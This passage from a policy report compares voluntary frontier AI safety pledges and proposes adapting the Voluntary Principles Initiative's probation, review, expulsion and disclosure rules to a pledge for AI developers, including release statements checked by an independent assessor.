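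A company can also rewrite its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. Revision is sensible when the technology changes quickly, and the Seoul text allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the changes publicly. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they neared their red lines. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic replaced some of its binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry that it did not promise to follow alone.

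The companies argue that if one developer pauses and its competitors do not, the pause may do little except let a less careful developer take the lead. But the fourth Seoul commitment has no exception for competition. A company that kept developing a model above its threshold because a rival was doing the same would struggle to claim that it had kept the commitment, though nobody has the authority to rule on whether it had.

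### Consequences of a breach

The Seoul text has no procedure for complaints, suspension, removal or withdrawal. Under the 2024 rules, a member of the Initiative that stops reporting can at least lose its vote, whereas the Seoul signatories have no joint meeting or voting system.

The British government could presumably take a company off its own web page, but the page's history records only additions. The Future of Life Institute's table still counted Mistral and Z.ai as signatories in July 2026. The main consequence of not publishing has been criticism, which matters less to a company whose customers don't follow such lists.

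California's Senate Bill 53 has since given some of the frameworks more force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The companies' voluntary documents gave legislators something to build on. Stelling and colleagues write that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a company is less likely to violate a vague commitment.

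### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries drew up a code of conduct for AI developers in their "Hiroshima process", and a reporting system for it began in February 2025. A company that takes part answers a long questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

The shared questionnaire is an advantage over the Seoul commitments, under which each company decided how to organise its own framework. Readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question and see whether either avoided it. Full publication also prevents a problem with the Initiative's company reports, whose public version may differ from the one members receive.

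But participation is voluntary. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The companies that reported also had some of the best grades for sharing information, so the system seems to have attracted the developers that least needed encouragement.

### The EU code of practice

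The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can sign it to demonstrate that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Those obligations have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

The code is much more specific than the Seoul commitments. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and includes measurable risk levels. After a serious incident, they must report to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

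Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have taken no public position. A company that declines must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that it does.

Mistral signed the European code but had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. It may have given one to the AI Office, which would help regulators, but the public still could not read it.

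### New pledges in 2026

Developers have kept signing new pledges. The ones they made at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 were mainly about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, so they added little on severe risks.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September, after a meeting with President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to independent audits and to controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. An independent board-level committee is to review progress reports on these controls.

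The audits go beyond anything the companies promised in Seoul, but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, though the plan depends on auditors doing so.

Much depends on who the auditors are. Twelve days before Duball's report, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to work inside every frontier company and keep full editorial control over their findings. They also said that a frontier company should not own or govern its evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that payment should never depend on the findings. The White House commitment does not appear to include these demands.

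In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published on 10 November, governments acknowledged that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed the ten Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit focused on UK-US relations, drafted the principles after King Charles invited the companies and others to a meeting in Scotland.

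### The proposed Manchester Compact

The British government wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
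- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second guardrail would address a gap in incident reporting. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and the institute found no such commitment from xAI or Mistral. Laws in California, New York and the EU already require some reports, but a company's duties depend on where it operates and how each law defines an incident.

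The third could be strong or weak, because the government has not said who would choose the experts, what they could see, or whether they could publish findings a developer disliked. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered to evaluate companies' models and is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Those standards may answer some of these questions. The institute has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even a fully independent expert might therefore be unable to confirm that a more powerful system was safe.

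The compact has no agreed text and no signatories. Burnham addressed his call to nations. He has discussed the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it is unclear whether companies would sign. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK needs the United States and China on board. The two countries have 14 of the 20 Seoul signatories, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

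The British government has also prioritised this agreement over a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations are slow, Britain could have neither the agreement nor the law throughout 2027.

### The pledges compared

| | Entry test | Duty to report | Outside check | Exit or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
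| Seoul commitments (agreed text) | None | A framework by February 2025, then public updates with exceptions | None required | No provision |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (in use) | Open to developers of advanced AI | A standard questionnaire, for those that take part | Readers can compare the published answers | A company can simply not report |
| EU code of practice (in use) | Open to developers of general-purpose AI, who can sign single chapters | Frameworks and incident reports to the authorities | The EU AI Office receives the frameworks | A company can decline the code but not the AI Act |
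| White House Joint Commitment (agreed text) | None announced | Progress reports to a board-level committee | Independent audits | No enforcement mechanism announced |
| Manchester Compact (proposal) | Undecided | Open disclosure of risks and quick incident reports | Independent experts | Not among the four guardrails |

None of these arrangements is known to let signatories remove one another. The EU has the most power over a company that refuses to take part, because the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code, as long as it offers its models in Europe.

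## Which rules a frontier AI pledge could borrow

A frontier AI pledge could borrow the Initiative's stated grounds for removal and its disclosure of NGO income with fairly small changes. The deadlines would work badly because developers release models much faster than the Initiative acts, and the expulsion vote would work badly because the companies voting would be direct rivals. No published proposal appears to apply the Initiative's rules to AI, so these judgements are inferences from the rules' record with oil and mining companies.

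### A release without a promised test

Suppose a pledge has 10 companies, 8 governments and 12 NGOs. One of the companies has promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It releases a model without running the test. Two weeks later, an NGO member notices that the company's published safety documents don't include a result for it.

Under the ordinary route in the 2024 rules, the developer would generally have at least six months to correct the problem. It could run the test in the fifth month and the case would close, even though the public had been using an untested model until then. If it never ran the test, expelling it would take at least 30 months.

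In 2026 the leading developers released new models every few months, and sometimes every few weeks. A developer that released one every three months would release ten more before the members could expel it over the first.

The Initiative's other procedures would fit the case only slightly better. The grievance procedure covered only a "sustained lack of efforts", and one missed test would hardly count as that. The Compliance Review Process allows action on a single serious failure but sets no deadline.

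The developer would also have a good chance of surviving the vote. The table applies the 75% rule with every member present.

| Pillar | Members | Votes needed to expel | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Governments | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| NGOs | 12 | 9 | 4 |

Recusals could make expulsion impossible if members who stood aside still counted as present. Suppose the developer and two companies that had invested in it stood aside. Only seven companies could then vote, but the pillar would need eight votes. Likewise, if four NGOs with grants from the developer stood aside, the other eight could not produce the nine votes their pillar needs.

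Such ties are common in AI. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to many of the other companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

### The rules one by one

#### Probation

The Initiative's probation lasts two to five years. A developer that releases a model every three months would release eight during even the shortest probation. A pledge could instead measure probation in releases, and make a developer a full member once an independent assessor had confirmed that it kept its promises for two models in a row.

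A frontier AI pledge should put its founders through probation too, which the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rules do not do. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and most of them would probably be founders of any serious pledge. If founders were exempt, probation would apply mainly to smaller developers that joined later.

The closed-door session in the Initiative's probation is worth copying. Under the 2024 rules, an Engaged company had to discuss its risk assessments in detail at such a session if the Board had material questions about the company's plan. An AI developer could discuss unpublished test results in the same way, as long as rival companies were excluded.

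Rivals should not vote on admission either. In its antitrust policy, IAB, a trade body for online advertising, calls membership criteria that exclude or disadvantage others a "red flag" for legal review. A fixed test that any developer can pass seems much safer than a vote by its competitors.

#### Peer review across pillars

The Initiative requires at least one of the two reviewers to come from a different pillar, and an AI pledge should go further by taking both from outside the company pillar. A rival developer might exaggerate a flaw to hurt a competitor, overlook one in the hope of similar treatment, or use the review to learn trade secrets. Rivals would understand the tests very well, but government AI institutes and NGOs that evaluate models also have the skills to review companies.

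Reviews based on the member's own slides would be even weaker in AI than in mining. When soldiers shoot someone at a mine, neighbours see it, and a local NGO may be able to challenge the company's account. If an AI developer skips a safety test, the only people who know are likely to be its own employees and any outside testers it hired.

The 2024 rules expected companies admitted under them to report to the Plenary at least once every three years, but an AI pledge would need a review for every major release. The Initiative's 14-day limit for answering leftover questions in writing would suit an AI pledge well, especially if the developer had to publish the answers.

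#### Complaints by members

Oxfam's complaint about Yanacocha shows that a determined member can get an outsider into a mine, but it took about two years of mediation, which would be far too slow for an AI pledge. The pledge should accept complaints from anyone, including employees who want to stay anonymous, because members would rarely witness a breach themselves. Rivals would need to show evidence before their complaints went ahead, because otherwise they could use complaints to disrupt each other's launches.

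Even a fast complaint procedure can act too late, because a complaint about a missed test normally comes after the release, and the model may cause harm before anyone complains. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can copy them and nobody can recall the model. The pledge therefore needs a check before release that doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

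#### Grounds for removal

A stated list of grounds would be one of the most useful things to borrow, since the Seoul commitments have none. The Initiative's five termination thresholds would need some changes:

- **Non-implementation** should name specific breaches, such as releasing a model without a promised test. "Serious unwillingness" leaves too much to argue about.
- **Administrative non-compliance** could stay almost as it is, with automatic suspension for a missed report.
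- **False information** would matter more than in mining because outsiders can see so little. The Initiative requires proof that the member lied deliberately. A pledge could suspend a developer for any materially false statement about a test and keep expulsion for deliberate ones.
- **Non-engagement** could stay as it is.
- **Reputational harm** should go. AI companies are involved in so many political disputes that a government or a rival could use this ground against almost any of them.

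The list also needs a ground that the Initiative lacks. Developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them, so the developer in the example could delete the promised test a week before the release and say it had broken no promise. The pledge could prevent this by applying the version in force 90 days before a release, unless the newer version was stricter. This would sometimes hold a developer to a test that its researchers considered outdated.

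#### Expulsion by vote of each pillar

Every pillar must agree to expel a member, so NGOs could not on their own expel a company just because they disliked it, and governments could not on their own remove an NGO for criticising them.

But the company vote would be unreliable in AI. Whether or not a developer broke its promise, its competitors might protect it because any of them could miss a test next time, or vote to expel it because they want its customers. An independent panel could establish the facts, and governments and NGOs could vote on the consequences. The companies would help choose the panel before anyone knew which of them it would judge.

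#### Confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous, and test methods may show a competitor how to build a similar product. The Initiative's broad confidentiality rule would protect this information, but it would also hide whether the developer had run the tests at all.

A pledge could publish the name and date of each promised test, who ran it, and whether the model stayed below the developer's threshold. The assessor could keep the methods and detailed results confidential. The public would then learn much more about a missed test than it can about a compliance case in the Initiative, and rivals would learn little they could use.

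#### NGO income from other members

The Initiative's rule that NGOs disclose their income from other members would suit a frontier AI pledge, because some of the organisations best able to judge a developer may depend on it for money or access to its models.

The disclosures should be public and should include free computing, early access to models and shares in AI companies. Companies and governments should make them too. A government that is one of a developer's largest customers has at least as strong an interest in the outcome as an NGO with a small grant. Strict recusal could exclude the NGOs with the most technical knowledge, but they could still give evidence to the panel, which would probably be a better use of that knowledge than a vote.

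### Competition law

Mining companies also compete, and the Initiative applies its antitrust policies throughout the Compliance Review Process. But the legal risk looks much greater for AI developers, and someone has already sued.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for cooperation on a slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed with his proposals. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

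The companies knew about the antitrust risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would not wait for one.

A promise to run safety tests is different from an agreement on pace, though a test can also delay a product's release. The risk seems lowest when each developer keeps promises it wrote itself and an independent body checks them, and highest when nine companies can vote to expel a tenth, which then loses business as a result.

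Sharing information is a further problem. It is one of the activities the OECD examines in a paper on competition law and joint initiatives for responsible business. There would be an obvious concern if a developer told its rivals about unreleased models and launch dates during an implementation review.

#### An exemption or guidance

Few specialists want Congress to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Almost none wanted a special exemption. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance from the authorities would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the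 AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

A pledge's members could ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a plan. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured such letters. A letter would reassure companies about the government, but private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue. Another expert thought that an earlier Supreme Court decision about professional engineers may bar judges and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

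A standards body could also reduce the risk. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue for governing AI through voluntary standards that companies and others develop in an open process. They call this a "second-best" approach for a world where ideal governance is out of reach. If an open standard defined the biological weapons test, rivals could help write that standard without having a say in the case, and the panel would only have to decide whether the developer had run the test.

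### A redraft

The table sets out one possible redraft. Its deadlines are suggestions and do not come from a published proposal.

| Subject | The Initiative | Redraft for AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a breach | Generally 6 to 24 months | 30 days | Rushed tests |
| Missed report | The Board reviews it and the Plenary may vote on suspension | Automatic suspension after 7 days | Penalties for honest mistakes |
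| Recusal | Members with relevant ties stand aside but may still count as present | They stand aside and leave the count | Few voters left |
| Expulsion | 75% of each pillar | 75% of governments and 75% of NGOs, after a panel's finding | Companies may refuse to join |
| Reasons | A "high-level description" for members | A published finding | Lawsuits and vaguer promises |
| Outside check | Optional | Independent assurance for every major release | Money, delay and the risk of leaks |

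The most important new report would be a release statement listing every test the developer had promised and whether it had run each one. The developer would send the statement to the assessor at least seven days before a release and publish it on release day.

#### The same case under the redraft

If the developer published no statement, its suspension would begin on day 7 without a vote. The assessor would then have until day 37 to inspect the records and publish a finding, and the developer would have until day 67 to run the test while the assessor watched. If the developer refused, the chair could call an online meeting at three weeks' notice, as the Initiative's rules already allow, and the vote would be held around day 88. The developer might have released one more model by then, compared with ten under the Initiative's ordinary route.

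If the company ran the test in time, the suspension would end but the finding would stay public. Customers would know that they had used an untested model for up to two months.

A developer might also admit in its statement that it had not run the test. The assessor would then know a week before the release and could publish a warning on release day. Only the developer or a government with legal powers could stop the release. For a model with public weights, the week before release may be the only useful time to act.

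The hardest case is a developer that falsely says it ran the test. No automatic rule would catch this, so the assessor would have to look at the test records or hear from an employee.

#### Suspension without silence

Inactive members of the Initiative lose their vote and their access to meetings. Excluding a suspended developer from meetings would be a mistake in an AI pledge, because the developer could then avoid the people with the most questions for it. It should lose its vote and the right to advertise its membership, but still have to attend meetings, report and answer questions.

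Expelling a member could harm a frontier AI pledge more than it would harm the Initiative, because there are few leading AI developers. If the Initiative lost one of its 33 companies, it would still cover most of the large mining groups it has now. A pledge that expelled a leading developer could lose its only regular contact with some of the most capable models. Members should therefore use expulsion mainly against a developer that has stopped cooperating altogether.

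#### What independent assurance would take

The redraft depends heavily on the assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. When assessors see more, the developer can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. The paper proposes audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which would check a developer's claims and evaluate its practices against standards.

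An assessor with that access could tell whether the developer had run the biological weapons test. It would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services, so it would need very good security. Qualified people are scarce, and many have worked for the developers. To protect the assessor's independence, the companies could pay into a common fund, and the panel could choose who assesses whom.

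Assurance also has to be fast. Costa's review of one mine took two months, and a similar review before every release would delay some models longer than the test itself. The assessor could check a developer's systems thoroughly once a year and then, at each release, confirm only that the developer ran the promised tests.

#### The cost of the other changes

Thirty days may be too short for some tests. The assessor could allow more time if the developer restricted access to the model until the tests were finished. This condition would give the developer a reason to test before the release.

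Automatic suspension would sometimes punish a developer for a clerical error. That seems acceptable if the suspension ends on the day the missing statement arrives.

Removing recused members from the count can leave too few voters. In the example, if the accused developer and four partners left the company pillar, the remaining five would fall below the Initiative's 51% quorum. The redraft avoids this by giving companies no vote on expulsion, but recusals could also leave too few governments. If two of the eight governments recused themselves because of contracts with the developer, five of the other six would have to agree, so any two could block the expulsion.

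Published findings would help people who want to sue the developer. That may be fair if the model harmed them, but it would also encourage developers to promise less. A standard list of tests would limit this, because a developer that left out a test would have to do so openly.

### What a developer would lose

Even a fast expulsion might do little harm to a leading developer, which could keep selling its models and say that it still followed the pledge. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Ensuring positive impact on the ground* lists the benefits of taking part, such as sharing lessons with other members and working together on difficult problems. Large AI developers can get much of this without a pledge. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI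 Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Governments and lenders could give the pledge more force by tying contracts, loans or legal duties to it. The Voluntary Principles have several such ties.

#### Loans

The World Bank Group decided in 2004 that the oil, gas and mining projects it supports should operate in line with the Principles. In 2006 and 2007, both the IFC and the Group's insurance arm, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), adopted a performance standard on security that contains the Principles' key content, as did the Equator banks, a group of lenders with common social and environmental rules (MIGA, 2008). A company that wants their money for a mine has to meet that standard, whether or not it belongs to the Initiative.

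#### Trade rules

The Voluntary Principles, a voluntary text from 2000, have become part of what some companies must do to sell metal. The OECD's guidance on minerals from conflict areas includes a model policy under which companies commit to the Principles when they or their suppliers use security forces. Since January 2021, an EU regulation has required importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold to check their supply chains in line with that guidance. *Promoting Coherence between the OECD Guidance and the Voluntary Principles* (Simpson, Nénot and O'Keefe, 2020) also describes plans by the London Metal Exchange to make metal brands assess their supply chains, with an audit by the end of 2022 for those that found warning signs.

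#### How well the ties have worked

These ties are to the text of the Principles, not to membership of the Initiative. A company could keep its loans and customers after being expelled if it still followed the Principles, and could lose both while a full member if it ignored them.

Their record is mixed. The IFC had already adopted the performance standard when it paid Dinant in 2009, but the standard did not prevent the failures its ombudsman later found. NYU Law's *Preventing Violations* (2017) notes that the IFC's much-admired rules make its clients responsible for due diligence. A lender that relies on its borrowers' checks has much the same problem as the Initiative, which relies on its members' reports.

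Audits have missed problems too. Simpson and colleagues describe an African gold mine where journalists alleged continuing violence by state security forces. Some of its ore went to a Swiss refiner that had passed an industry audit on conflict minerals. One person Simpson and colleagues interviewed said auditors "do not look enough at human rights and security issues". The journalists' work, not the audit, threatened the refiner's business. Canon said it would ask its suppliers to stop using the refiner if the allegations proved true.

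#### Ties for AI

A government could refuse to buy a new model until the assessor had confirmed that the developer ran the promised tests. A bank could put the same condition in a loan for a data centre. Legislators could require developers to keep the promises they publish, as California already does, or give signatories an easier way to show that they comply with a law, as the EU does.

The condition should depend on the assessor's finding, not on membership. If expelled developers automatically lost their government contracts, their rivals would gain from every expulsion, and the antitrust risk would grow. Developers outside the pledge should be able to qualify by passing the same checks. They would then gain little by staying out, and a government could not easily use the pledge to shut out foreign competitors.

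Procurement conditions would have the least effect on the developers that governments need most. If only two or three companies can supply a model good enough for an army or a tax office, the buyer may waive the condition. Publishing the waiver and the reasons for it would at least show that the government knew it was buying an untested model.

#### Refusal to join

A strict pledge would probably have fewer signatories. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have each stayed out of at least one existing pledge. A developer that refused to sign would not be bound by the rules and would avoid the delays that signatories faced.

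Large AI companies may object much more to automatic suspension and to losing their vote on expulsion than to independent assurance. Six of them accepted independent audits in the White House commitment of September 2026, but no existing AI pledge is known to have asked them for either of the other two. If governments had to choose, they should give up the expulsion vote before the independent assessor, because a developer that could never be expelled would still find it hard to hide a missing test if it had to show an outsider its test records.
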